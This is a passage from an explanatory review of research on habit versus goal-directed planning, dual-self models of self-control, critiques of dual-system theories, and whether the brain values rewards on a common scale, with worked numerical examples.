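With more training, the rat might narrow the chain's value to either 3 or 5. Planning could then no longer reveal that the chain was better than the lever, so VPI would be 0 and the rat would act out of habit. But if the chain could be worth 4 or 6, VPI would be 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and planning would again be worth the delay. The rat is equally uncertain in both cases, but its uncertainty matters only when the two options are close in value.

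In simulations of Keramati and colleagues' model, animals given 40 training trials responded to devaluation, while those given 240 at first did not. The model also fits an experiment in which people responded slowly while they worked out a rule, sped up once they knew it, and slowed down again after it changed. Its main weakness is the assumption that the planning system has access to the true values. In a complete beginner, that system's estimates would be no better than the habit system's, so consulting it would waste time.

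Dickinson had an older theory, in which an action stays goal-directed as long as the animal experiences a link between how fast it works and how much it earns. An overtrained animal works at a steady rate and no longer experiences this link. Keramati and colleagues compared what the three theories predict after extensive training:

| Available actions | Dickinson | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
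|---|---|---|---|
| One | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two, same outcome | Habit | Either | Goal-directed |
| Two, different outcomes of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Two, different outcomes of clearly unequal value | Habit | Goal-directed | Habit |

Existing experiments matched the first and third rows, where the theories make the same predictions. Nobody had yet tested the predictions in the other two rows with both actions available at once.

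All three theories are attempts to explain an effect of overtraining that researchers have struggled to reproduce in people. The two newer ones also assume that a habit contains an estimate of value. If habits reflect only past repetition, as Miller and colleagues argue, the habit system has no value estimate whose uncertainty the brain could assess.

### Looking for an arbitrator in the brain

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, looked for brain activity that tracked how reliable each system was. In the task, as described in Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator*, participants in a scanner chose left or right twice to move through a series of on-screen rooms, and collected the coins in the last one. In some rounds only one colour of coin was worth money, so they had to plan a route to it.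 In others every colour counted, and they could rely more on choices that had earned money before. The researchers also varied how predictably a choice led to a particular room.

In their model, each system's reliability depends on its recent errors. Cached values become less reliable when rewards differ from what the person expected, and the planner becomes less reliable when she ends up somewhere unexpected. If she reaches a room she thought she had a 90% chance of reaching, the planner's error is 0.1. If she had given that room a 10% chance, the error would be 0.9.

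Activity in two frontal regions, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, tracked how reliable each system was and how the two compared. The connection between these regions and the posterior putamen, which Tricomi and colleagues had linked to habits, changed depending on which system was in control according to the model. The researchers found no such change in connections with planning regions. O'Doherty suggested that habit may be the default and that the arbitrator acts as a brake on it, though he presented this as an idea to test.

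Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, again found reliability signals in the inferior prefrontal cortex. They gave 24 adults a similar task with either two or four options at the second step. People tended to plan more when there were more options, although the researchers had expected the harder version to overwhelm planning. Participants fell back on cached values only when the task was complex and it was also hard to predict where their choices would lead.

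The scans are correlational, so they don't show that these regions determine which system has control. The regions may also have a more general role, since *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* found activity that overlapped with the activity in Lee's study when people weighed what they had learned from others against what they had learned for themselves.

In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and people planned less and relied more on model-free learning. Disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with low working-memory capacity. This is evidence that planning depends on these regions, but not that they arbitrate between planning and habit, because impairing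 planning alone would also shift the balance towards habit.

### Stress, distraction and stakes

Daw and colleagues predicted that a demanding second task would discourage planning. In 2013 Ross Otto and colleagues reported that people doing the two-step task did plan less on trials that also required them to keep numbers in mind. As with the magnetic stimulation, the second task may have impaired planning itself rather than changed how the brain chose between systems.

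The evidence on stress is weaker. In two early experiments, people under acute stress kept responding for a food they no longer wanted, whether the stress came before they learned the task or after the food was devalued. *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* repeated both experiments as exactly as possible with larger samples and did not find the effect. But even the unstressed participants responded equally for valued and devalued outcomes, so they had no goal-directed control for stress to disrupt. *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* also found no shift towards habit after acute stress. In contrast, *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* measured how strongly people represented outcomes and responses from patterns of brain activity, and found that stress weakened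 the representation of outcomes. Stress may well change how people process a task, but it doesn't reliably make them keep responding after devaluation.

Varying the rewards at stake is a better test of whether people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes. In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), Wouter Kool and colleagues used the original two-step task, in which planning earns people little extra, and a new version in which people who plan earn more. They raised the rewards on some trials. People planned more on these trials in the new version, but not in the original.

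The rule that Keramati and colleagues proposed explains this result better than uncertainty alone. On a high-stakes trial, the gain from planning is five times as large, while the average reward rate, which determines how much reward is lost by delaying, rises less because most other trials are unchanged. Uncertainty alone doesn't easily explain the result, because multiplying a reward by five scales up both systems' uncertainty equally.

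### Planning and habit working together

The systems could also divide the work of a decision, rather than one system winning control each time. Daw and colleagues mention that a planner could search a few steps ahead and then use a cached value for everything beyond that. Someone planning a trip might work out how to reach the station and rely on a general sense that the journey from there is pleasant.

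Planning could also train cached values while the animal is doing something else. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed an algorithm of this kind, called Dyna, in 1990. The rat in the earlier example still has a cached value of 9.99 for pressing a lever after losing its appetite for the food. If its planning system simulates a press and the now worthless result, the usual learning rule with a rate of 0.2 lowers the cached value to 7.99. After ten simulated presses the value is about 1.07, although the rat hasn't touched the lever. The rat would then pass a devaluation test without planning during the test.

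Samuel Gershman and colleagues found some support for this idea in 2014. Their participants learned a sequence of choices and then learned that the rewards at a later step had changed. A distracting task made them less likely to revise their earlier choices, but a short rest before the test reversed this effect. If they had planned only at the moment of choice, they should not have needed the rest.

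Habit may also determine which goal a person pursues, while planning determines how to reach it. Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris reported in 2015 that after a reward, people were more likely to pursue the goal they had just been pursuing, even if the reward had come from a rare accident unrelated to that goal. They did so even when reaching the goal now took a different action, so a habit of repeating the earlier action could not explain it. Similarly, when a smoker finds her usual shop closed and crosses the road to a petrol station, habit may supply the goal of buying cigarettes and planning the route.

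*Hierarchical Action Control* argues for the opposite kind of collaboration, in which planning starts a habitual sequence, such as the familiar drive home. People also seem to adjust how much they rely on a practised sequence. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, at least half of the participants adjusted how much the sequence influenced them depending on whether it suited their current goal, even though they had only 600 milliseconds to respond.

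### Plans that stop at a loss

Pavlovian responses can affect the planning process itself. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to plan routes of two to eight moves between six boxes on a screen. Each move won or lost a known amount. Each step offered two options, so eight moves allowed 256 routes. The researchers suspected that people simplify such problems by *pruning*, or no longer evaluating a route as soon as it runs into a large loss.

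Suppose one route loses 70 and then gains 140, while another gains only 20. The first is worth 70 overall. If a person looks no further than the loss half the time, she values the first route at −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0 on average, and takes the second. Ordinary loss aversion has a weaker effect. Participants treated losses as about 1.4 times as bad as equal gains were good, which would make the first route worth −98 + 140 = 42, still better than 20.

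Huys and colleagues tested whether people's tendency to prune (to stop planning along a route after a large loss) depended on how much money pruning cost them. Three groups faced large losses of 70, 100 or 140. In the 140 group, an equally good route always avoided the large loss, so pruning cost nothing. In the other two groups, pruning cost people money, but the estimated tendency to prune was about the same in all three. Forty of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop planning after a large loss than at other points, and a model with pruning fitted the data better than one with loss aversion alone.

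Huys and colleagues call this pruning Pavlovian because a loss seems to suppress further thought as a threatening cue suppresses movement, and because people kept pruning even when it hurt them. They also found a more familiar Pavlovian effect, in which participants were drawn to a box that often led to a large reward. When participants had one move left, they moved there about 40% of the time and lost 20, although they could have gained 20 by moving elsewhere.

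The pruning may have other explanations. Over a 90-minute session, people might keep using a rule of thumb that usually saves effort, even if the rule isn't innate. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* instead models pruning with a planner that extends a branch only if the information it might gain justifies the time.

Volunteers with a greater number of mild depressive symptoms pruned more after losses, but pruning was unrelated to neuroticism, a known risk factor for depression. The researchers' theory predicts that people at risk of depression prune more than others, but that people who are currently depressed prune less because their serotonin is low. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* tested depressed people on the task but did not measure brain chemistry, so it could not test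 the theory's claim about serotonin.

### Planners, doers and hot states

Daw and colleagues contrast their theory with economic accounts in which an impulsive system interferes with a rational one. In their model, planning and habit pursue the same rewards and lead to different choices only when their estimates differ. Neither of the newer arbitration theories therefore explains why someone would pay to remove an option in advance. A *commitment device* removes an option in this way, or makes it harder or more expensive to take.

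In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin divide a person into a planner who cares about her whole life and a series of doers who each care only about the present. The planner can influence a doer through guilt, which spoils some of the doer's pleasure, or through rules that limit the doer's choices. A rule such as "never borrow to pay for holidays" saves the effort of policing each decision, but it also applies on the rare occasion when borrowing would be wise. People should therefore be willing to give up some flexibility so that they need less willpower.

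In *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006), Drew Fudenberg and David Levine describe a patient long-run self that can restrain a series of short-run selves. Restraint lowers utility, and the loss grows with the immediate pleasure the short-run self gives up. They argue that a mental load increases this loss, which would explain why distracted people find temptation harder to resist. In their account, people can limit temptation in advance by carrying little cash on a night out.

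Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004) models a person who has one set of preferences but whose decision-making sometimes malfunctions. In a "cold" state she chooses sensibly. A cue can put her into a "hot" state, in which she takes the drug whatever the consequences, and past use makes cues more likely to have this effect. She knows this, so when cold she may avoid places with cues or enter rehabilitation.

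### Paying for an empty minibar

A woman on a diet checks into a hotel room with chocolate in the minibar. Suppose eating it would give her pleasure worth £4 tonight and do harm she values at £10 later, a net loss of £6. How much would she pay to have the staff empty the minibar?

In a simple version of Fudenberg and Levine's model, restraint costs some multiple of the pleasure forgone. If the multiple is 0.5, resisting the chocolate costs her 0.5 × £4 = £2. That is less than the £6 she would lose by eating it, so she would resist, but she would still pay up to £2 to avoid the effort. After an exhausting day the multiple might be 2. Resisting would then cost £8, so she would give in and lose £6, and she would pay up to £6 in advance to prevent this. The planner in Thaler and Shefrin's model would pay for similar reasons, since guilt is also unpleasant.

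Bernheim and Rangel wrote about addictive drugs, but their reasoning also applies here. If the sight of the chocolate has a 30% chance of putting her into a hot state, her expected loss is 0.3 × £6 = £1.80, and that is the most she would pay. If she were sure to stay cold, she would pay nothing, because resisting takes no effort in this model.

The models also predict different effects from penalties. Suppose she could arrange to pay £20 on the spot if she opened the minibar. A short-run self, or a doer, would no longer want the chocolate, so restraint would take no effort. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, she would still eat it in a hot state, and the penalty would add 0.3 × £20 = £6 to her expected loss. Hiding the chocolate would work better in their model, because she reacts to the cue. In the simple dual-self model, hiding it would not help as long as she knew it was there.

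The Pavlovian account, in which approach depends on how near the reward is, also suggests that keeping away from a reward works better than penalties for approaching it. For example, someone who knows that she goes into every bakery she passes could plan a route to work that avoids them.

In 2018 the economist Séverine Toussaert published an experiment on whether people pay to avoid temptations they expect to resist. Her participants did a tedious task for money, and the temptation was to stop and read a story. Between a quarter and a third of them preferred not to have the story available, although they expected to resist it. Almost all of those who got access to it anyway did resist. Their preference is hard to explain if people remove temptations only to prevent lapses, but it makes sense if resisting takes effort. However, a story is a mild temptation compared with a drug, and people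 with addictions may have more reason to fear a lapse than the effort of resisting.

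## How many systems there are, and whether they are systems

Theories of arbitration take it for granted that there are separate systems to arbitrate between. The usual argument for separate systems has three premises:

1. Some manipulations change one way of evaluating actions and spare another.
2. The features that distinguish these ways of evaluating come in clusters. For example, responses that ignore their outcomes also tend to be fast, effortless and unintended.
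3. The best explanation of the clusters is that separate processes produce them.

In *The Unity of Higher Cognition*, Sorensen (2016) calls the second claim the dual-cluster thesis and the third the dual-systems thesis, and doubts both. The first claim is the most secure, at least for rats, in which damage to two neighbouring brain regions has opposite effects on devaluation tests. But dissociations alone don't show how many processes there are, or whether a response with one feature is likely to have the others. If six two-way features varied independently, there could be 2⁶ = 64 kinds of process, only two of which exist under a strict two-system theory.

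### Whether the features go together

Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, question both the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. Their main complaint, according to Evans and Stanovich, is that the features attributed to each system don't reliably occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, make the same complaint about four features: whether a process is conscious, intended, controllable and efficient (needing little attention). They argue that nobody has shown these features to correlate, and that there are good reasons to think they don't.

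A forum post, *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, recounts one of their examples. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People asked for the price of the ball tend to think of 10 cents first, although the answer is 5 cents. No known manipulation makes a different number come to mind first, so the response is uncontrollable. It is also intended, because 10 cents occurs only to someone who is trying to solve the problem. The usual lists, however, put "uncontrollable" and "unintended" together.

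The example shows that one feature can occur without another, but the features could still be correlated despite many exceptions. To show that they are unrelated, researchers would have to measure all four in a fair sample of mental processes, and it is hard to say what a fair sample would be.

Evans and Stanovich agree that the features attributed to each type do not always occur together, but reply that a theory of two types needs only one feature that always separates them. Their Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning they run whenever their trigger appears and make little demand on working memory. The hypothetical thinking that defines Type 2 relies on working memory and on *cognitive decoupling*, the ability to keep an imagined situation separate from one's beliefs about the real one. Melnikoff and Bargh answer that a defining feature would yield no predictions if it correlated with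 no other features. They also quote several passages in which defenders of the theory still describe Type 1 processes as fast and effortless.

Evans and Stanovich predict particular correlations and say when they should disappear, so that answer is not decisive against their theory, as it would be against one without any correlates. In one reasoning task, people see four cards marked A, D, 3 and 7, and are asked which they must turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Only about 10% correctly choose A and 7. More intelligent people do better, as expected if the task needs working memory. The relation with intelligence largely disappears when the cards describe certain familiar situations, which people can judge from experience.

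A more awkward problem is that a process can have one mark of Type 1 processing, autonomy, without the other, independence from working memory. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed. They can't help reading the word, so reading is autonomous, and it slows them down if the word names another colour. Yet *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing* (Melnikoff and Kurdi, 2025) cites an experiment in which loading people's working memory eliminated this slowdown.

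The definition of Type 2 processing also fits poorly with the study of motivation. Evans and Stanovich think that decoupling makes humans unique, and that other animals have only a limited ability to act on an appraisal of consequences. But rats pass devaluation tests, so either rats have some Type 2 processing or goal-directed action doesn't require it. Evidence for two types of human reasoning is therefore not automatically evidence for separate habitual and goal-directed systems.

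### Two tests for habit that can disagree

Dickinson's criteria imply a smaller cluster, because a habit should be insensitive to both devaluation and contingency degradation. Most studies test only one of these. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making*, a review of mainly rodent experiments, finds that the two tests can give different results. Rats with damage to the insular cortex ignored devaluation but still adjusted when pressing no longer affected the supply of food. Several other regions, including the dorsal hippocampus, seem necessary for adjusting to contingency degradation but not to devaluation.

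Even two ways of devaluing a food can give different results. After researchers removed dopamine from the prelimbic cortex, rats in one study did not respond to devaluation by overfeeding, while rats in another still responded to devaluation by illness.

The two main tests may give different results because model-based evaluation multiplies an outcome's probability, P(o | a), by its current worth, u(o), and a rat could fail to update either one. A rat that could not update u(o) would keep working for spoiled food but could still notice that food arrives whether or not it presses the lever. If it could not update P(o | a), it could stop working for spoiled food but would keep pressing when food arrived regardless.

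The insular and hippocampal results together form a double dissociation within planning. Researchers used the same kind of evidence to separate planning from habit, but here it seems more natural to say that one computation has two parts. A double dissociation therefore doesn't show whether two processes are separate systems or components of one system.

The cluster holds up better in the dorsal striatum, where damage to the dorsomedial part makes rats fail both kinds of test, while damage to the dorsolateral part makes them flexible on both.

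### How anyone decides to stop and think

In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) objects to what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that some responses are available only to slow, deliberate thought. He finds no solid evidence for this assumption and argues that it makes the switch from intuition to deliberation hard to explain. If people can recognize only by deliberating that 10 cents is the wrong price for the ball in the bat-and-ball problem, it is unclear what would prompt them to start deliberating. A commentary on his article, *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic but does not accurately describe behavior*, argues that even his revised theory constrains models too much, and that researchers should test which features each process has.

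Arbitration theories partly answer the switching problem. In the model by Keramati and colleagues, uncertainty about the cached values signals when to plan, so the animal need not already know what planning would reveal. But theories of motivation often include their own exclusivity assumption, that only deliberate evaluation can take account of changes in what leads to what.

### Automatic evaluations of pinecones and seeds

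Melnikoff and Kurdi tested this assumption in three preregistered experiments with 2,572 participants. The first experiment, with 751 participants, repeated the design of a 2019 study in which Kurdi, Samuel Gershman and Mahzarin Banaji had found evidence for the assumption.

Participants chose repeatedly between two invented social groups, the Niffians and the Laapians. One group always led to one shape and then a gain of 5 points, and the other led to a different shape and then a loss of 5. Some participants then watched the shapes lead to the opposite results. The groups did not appear during this phase, so their cached values could not change. But anyone who combined the two steps, from group to shape and from shape to points, could infer that the losing group would now bring a gain.

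The researchers measured automatic evaluations with the Implicit Association Test, in which people use two keys to sort names and words as fast as they can. They tend to respond faster when a group they like shares a key with good words. As in 2019, the automatic preference for the first group was about the same whether or not the results had reversed. But the reversal made participants less likely to choose the first group when they had to choose the one that would earn points. The earlier study had concluded from this contrast that deliberate evaluations are model-based and automatic ones are not.

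Participants could choose a group to earn points without liking it, however. Melnikoff and Kurdi also asked how warmly participants felt towards each group. The reversal did not affect these deliberate evaluations either. Melnikoff and Kurdi suggest that participants had taken the points as a sign of good or bad character. If so, a change in what the shapes did while neither group was present would give participants no reason to revise that judgment.

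The evidence for this explanation is weak. Participants rated the first group as more moral by only 0.09 standard deviations, and in a Bayesian analysis the data were almost equally likely with or without a difference. But the objection to the earlier study doesn't depend on this explanation, because a task in which neither kind of liking changes can't show that only one of them is model-based.

The second experiment, with 989 people, replaced the groups with pinecones and seeds. Participants tried to grow the biggest pig by choosing which of these to use as fuel for a machine that dispensed food or water to a piglet. One fuel produced the resource that made the piglet grow, and the other produced the one that made it shrink. After 20 choices, participants learned that there would be a second round. For some, nothing had changed. Others heard that the smallest pig would now win, or that food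 and water had swapped their effects, and either change made the other fuel the better choice. They then watched ten examples of food or water affecting the pig, without seeing either fuel.

The third experiment, with 832 people, used the same game but a different automatic measure. A photograph of a pinecone or a seed appeared for 75 milliseconds, followed by an abstract painting. Participants had to ignore the photograph and say whether the painting was pleasant. The score is how often they said "pleasant" after a photograph of the fuel that was better at first, minus how often they said it after a photograph of the other fuel. Positive numbers in the table mean that responses favoured the fuel that was better at first.

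| Measure | No change | New goal | Effects swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, stated warmth | 24.6 | 8.9 | 5.8 |
| Experiment 2, association test | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Experiment 3, stated warmth | 29.3 | 7.7 | 11.4 |
| Experiment 3, ratings of paintings | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Purely cached values would have stayed the same across each row, so automatic evaluations were evidently not purely model-free. People can partly control their answers in the association test, but an exploratory analysis of their errors traced the shift to the automatic part of their responses.

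Purely model-based evaluations should have become negative after either change, but none did. Suppose the planned preference reverses completely, the cached one stays the same, and planning has a weight w. The new preference is then (1 − 2w) times the old one. By this formula, when food and water swapped effects, planning had a weight of about 22% in the association test and 43% in the ratings of paintings, compared with 38% and 31% in the two sets of stated feelings. These estimates are crude, because the scales may not be linear, but they don't suggest that planning consistently contributes more to deliberate evaluations.

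The news of a change might merely have made people trust their old preferences less. This would shrink the scores towards zero without anyone working out which fuel was now better. A clear reversal would have ruled out this explanation.

If planning did affect the automatic evaluations, it may have done so indirectly. In Sutton's Dyna algorithm, planning retrains cached values between choices. Participants could likewise have revised each fuel's cached value by imagining using the fuel while they watched the new examples, then retrieved the revised value when they saw the photograph. Melnikoff and Kurdi consider this possible but untested. If it is right, automatic evaluation would still look up a cached value, but that value would not depend on direct experience alone.

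The experiments involved only 20 choices and measured liking, so they don't show that a well-practised habit responds to such changes. But they do count against inferring that an evaluation is model-free because it is automatic, or automatic because it is model-free. Melnikoff and Kurdi give an example from moral psychology, where researchers found that people use a mainly model-free process to learn to avoid harming others, and concluded that the avoidance might be automatic. Melnikoff and Kurdi also reject the argument that planning must be deliberate because a second task disrupts it, since the Stroop result shows that a second task can disrupt automatic processes too.

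### More than two ways to learn

In *Beyond simple dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, Collins and Cockburn (2020) question whether model-free and model-based learning are the right categories. They accept that the division has been useful but argue that it can distort the questions researchers ask, and they warn against assuming that each algorithm corresponds to a process in the mind.

The two algorithms don't cover everything, which is one reason for caution. Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins, in *What do RL models measure?*, set out what different fields mean by reinforcement learning, and include working memory and memory for particular events alongside the two standard kinds of learning. Someone can remember that the left key worked a moment ago without having averaged her past rewards or built a map of the task. A tendency to repeat past actions also fits neither algorithm, because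 it doesn't involve storing values or consequences.

Other algorithms fall between the two. One uses a *successor representation*, which stores how often each later situation tends to follow an action. The value of the action is then

V(a) = Σ M(a, s) × r(s)

where M(a, s) is the expected number of visits to situation s after action a, usually with later visits discounted, and r(s) is the reward there. Suppose pinecones have always led to food and then to a bigger pig. Ignoring discounting, M(pinecones, bigger pig) is 1. If a bigger pig is worth 1 and then becomes worth −1 because the goal has changed, the value of pinecones drops from 1 to −1 immediately. But if food starts to make pigs shrink, M still links pinecones to a bigger pig until the learner has used pinecones again, so their value stays at 1.

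A learner that uses a successor representation would pass a devaluation test but fail to notice a change further along the chain. Melnikoff and Kurdi included both kinds of change partly to look for this pattern, and found the two had similar effects. But in an ordinary devaluation test, a successor representation would be easy to mistake for full planning.

The boundary between the standard algorithms also depends on how the learner classifies its situation. Melnikoff and Kurdi give the example of someone who learns that a wine she took for a Chardonnay is a Riesling. Her cached value for Riesling now applies, so her evaluation of the wine can change at once, without her tasting it again or thinking about consequences. This flexibility comes from whatever process reclassified the wine, so a sudden change of preference does not by itself show that someone planned.

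### One process with different rules

Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that a single process could produce both intuitive and deliberate judgments by applying different rules. Their dispute with Evans and Stanovich centres on experiments in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from two statements. In one example, no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, and 71% of people accepted arguments of this kind as valid. The full results were:

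| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% accepted | 56% accepted |
| Invalid argument | 71% accepted | 10% accepted |

On average, validity raised acceptance of a conclusion by 32 percentage points and believability raised it by 47. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer interpret this as a conflict between two rules that a single process could apply. Evans and Stanovich concede that the conflict alone shows only that two things influence people's answers. They rely on what happens when people are rushed or have to keep something else in mind, which is that validity affects their answers less and believability affects them more. If a single process had just become less accurate, people would guess more and both effects would shrink.

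A defender of the single process could reply that people under pressure fall back on a rule that takes less effort. Evans and Stanovich find this implausible because the two kinds of answer involve different brain areas and relate differently to intelligence. For instance, more intelligent people are better at resisting believable but invalid conclusions, but only when they are told to reason logically. But different rules could draw on different brain areas and depend on different abilities. A single-process theory that includes an easy rule, a hard rule and a way of choosing between them makes many of the same predictions as a two-process theory.

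The single-process view of motivation is easier to test because it uses one particular rule, pursuing wanted outcomes, to explain most behaviour. Moors and her colleagues took this view of emotional actions, and in 2018 Jan De Houwer and colleagues argued that apparent habits in people may be goal-directed too.

Hidden goals, such as saving the snacks for later, are a good explanation of many devaluation results in people. They explain the remapping errors people make under time pressure less well, because it is hard to name a goal that the old response serves only for the first few hundred milliseconds. A defender of the hidden-goal explanation could say that rushed people pursue the right goal with an outdated belief about how to reach it. But a belief that causes errors only when people are in a hurry, and has more influence after more practice, is hard to distinguish from a habit.

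### Systems as distinguishable computations

The definition used so far requires that an experimenter be able to disturb one system while leaving the others intact. A weaker definition requires only that the systems perform different computations, so that some change in the world would alter the result of one but not the other. For example, one computer chip can run two programs. Damage to the chip might stop both, but an experimenter could still show that they compute different things by giving each the right inputs.

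Much of the theory still holds under the weaker definition of a system, because planning, cached values, repetition and Pavlovian prediction each respond to different changes in the world, however the brain carries them out.

In rodents, the stronger definition still has good support for habit and planning, because silencing the dorsolateral striatum makes overtrained mice flexible again but doesn't affect mice that are already flexible. In people, the evidence mostly supports the weaker definition. Practised and considered responses follow different rules, but there is less evidence that either can fail without affecting the other.

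The weaker definition doesn't fix the number of systems at three. Pavlovian responses would divide into those that use cached predictions and those that, like the rats' sudden attraction to the salt lever, depend on what the cue predicts and what the body needs. Habits might divide into those based on stored values and those based on repetition. Whether to count these as separate systems depends on what one wants to explain. Three systems may be enough to describe a conflict at a buffet, but choosing a drug's target may require finer divisions.

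It also makes each test less informative about the other features. If the dieter would reach for the lasagne even when she was full, her reaching doesn't depend on how much she currently values the food. A researcher would have to measure separately whether the reaching was also fast, effortless or unintended.

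## Whether all value is measured on one scale

Several models of motivation add together the contributions of different systems. The Pavlovian bias adds a cue's predicted reward to the learned value of acting, and models of the two-step task average a planned value with a cached one. These sums make sense only if the systems measure value in the same units. Someone who says that all of a person's values lie on one scale could mean any of three things:

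1. A single scale describes her choices, because she always takes the option with the higher number.
2. Her brain works out a number for each option on a single scale and compares the numbers.
3. A single reward signal trains all her behaviour.

An animal's choices can fit a single scale of value even if its brain does not compute values on one. Suppose a rat always takes food over water, and water over a running wheel. The values 3, 2 and 1 describe its choices, but so do 100, 2 and 1, and the rat may just follow a ranking without numbers. The economist Milton Friedman compared people who make such choices to an expert billiards player, who shoots as if he had mastered geometry but may not know any. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, cite this comparison and criticize neuroscientists for usually assuming that the economists' numbers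 exist in the brain.

The second claim does not imply the third either. A rat's brain could contain one learner trained only by food and another trained only by water, and still choose on a single scale by adding their estimates. If going left is worth 3 in food and 0 in water, and going right is worth 1 in food and 4 in water, the totals are 3 and 5, so the rat goes right.

### Immediate and delayed money

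In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues ran what *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* calls the first brain-imaging study of choices between earlier and later rewards. Participants chose between a smaller gift certificate and a larger one that would arrive later. Some brain regions, including the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the certificates was available that day. Regions in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex responded to the choices whatever the delay. McClure and colleagues proposed that an impatient system values immediate rewards and a patient one values rewards at any time.

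Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this idea in 2007 with ten participants, according to *Neural Correlates of Time Versus Money in Product Evaluation*. The participants chose between $20 now and a larger amount later. Kable and Glimcher used each person's choices to estimate how steeply value fell with delay:

subjective value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

For someone with a discount rate (k) of 0.01 per day, $40 in 30 days is worth 40/1.3, or about $31, today, so she waits for it instead of taking $20 now. Someone with a k of 0.1 values it at only $10 and takes the $20.

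Activity in the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex fell with delay as steeply as each person's choices implied. If the ventral striatum belonged to an impatient system, its activity should have fallen more steeply than that. This suggests a simpler explanation of the 2004 result. People value immediate money more, so a region that tracks overall value would respond to it more strongly.

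Later work, such as *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification*, treats it as established that the regions Kable and Glimcher measured track the discounted value of later rewards. But several systems could still contribute to that value before it reaches those regions.

### The case for a common currency

If the brain has a *common currency*, it compares rewards as different as food, money and company on a single scale. Dino Levy and Glimcher argued in 2012 that imaging studies had found one in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) summarises the evidence for this region and the ventral striatum. Both respond to many kinds of reward, including food, attractive faces and moral outcomes, and they respond more strongly when the expected value is higher. Their activity also predicts how people trade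 one kind of reward for another. Walasek and Brown doubt that there is a common currency, but their *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) describes a study in which activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked a person's exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

A theoretical argument for a common scale, which Sripada calls the "How else?" argument, is that without one the brain would need a separate exchange rate for every pair of goods. Ten goods would require 45 exchange rates and a hundred would require 4,950, whereas a common scale would require only one value for each good. If one food stopped being nourishing, the brain would have to revise that food's exchange rate with every other good. On a common scale, it would change only the value of that food.

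A brain region that seems to track how good something is in imaging studies might instead track how important it is. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that studies that use only rewards cannot separate the two, since a better reward is also more important. Studies that include large losses could separate them, because a large loss is important but bad.

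Researchers have also tested whether these signals influence choice. The best-studied region is the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons there that respond to the smell of a juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of it. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports that electrically stimulating the region can change choices. However, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found that rats still chose normally when the medial part was inactivated, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* says that studies that damaged or inactivated the region have had conflicting results. Other regions also carry value signals, so the brain might be able to make these choices without this one. The stimulation results suggest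 that some of these signals influence choice, but not that they measure everything a person values on one scale.

### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can compute such values but doubt that it usually does. They define value strictly, as a number that belongs to an item itself and can be compared with the number for any other item. Many choices can be made without such a number. For example, a thirsty person offered an orange or a car can take the orange because only the orange would quench her thirst. When two options are nearly equal, she could pick at random or repeat her last choice.

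People also use shortcuts. In the *priority heuristic*, a person compares two gambles on one feature at a time, such as the worst possible result, and stops as soon as one gamble is clearly better. Hayden and Niv note that this rule reproduces several well-known oddities in how people choose between gambles, without giving any gamble an overall value.

They also question how researchers measure value. Researchers infer it from choices, but choices also depend on attention, on recent choices and, as preference reversals show, on how the experimenter asks. If a theorist counts all these influences as part of an apple's value, so that the apple is worth less just after someone chooses an orange, then value can change with every event and explains nothing that the events don't already explain. Brain activity that rises with value might also reflect attention, or how vigorously the person is about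 to act.

Hayden and Niv suggest that animals instead learn directly how likely they should be to take each action. One algorithm of this type, a *policy gradient* method, gives each action a weight that determines its probability. After an action, its weight rises if the reward was better than average and falls if it was worse. Suppose the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right always gives 0.9. A cached-value learner ends up with estimates of 1 and 0.9, while a policy learner keeps widening the gap between the two weights until it almost always presses left, so its weights don't show that the right lever is nearly as good.

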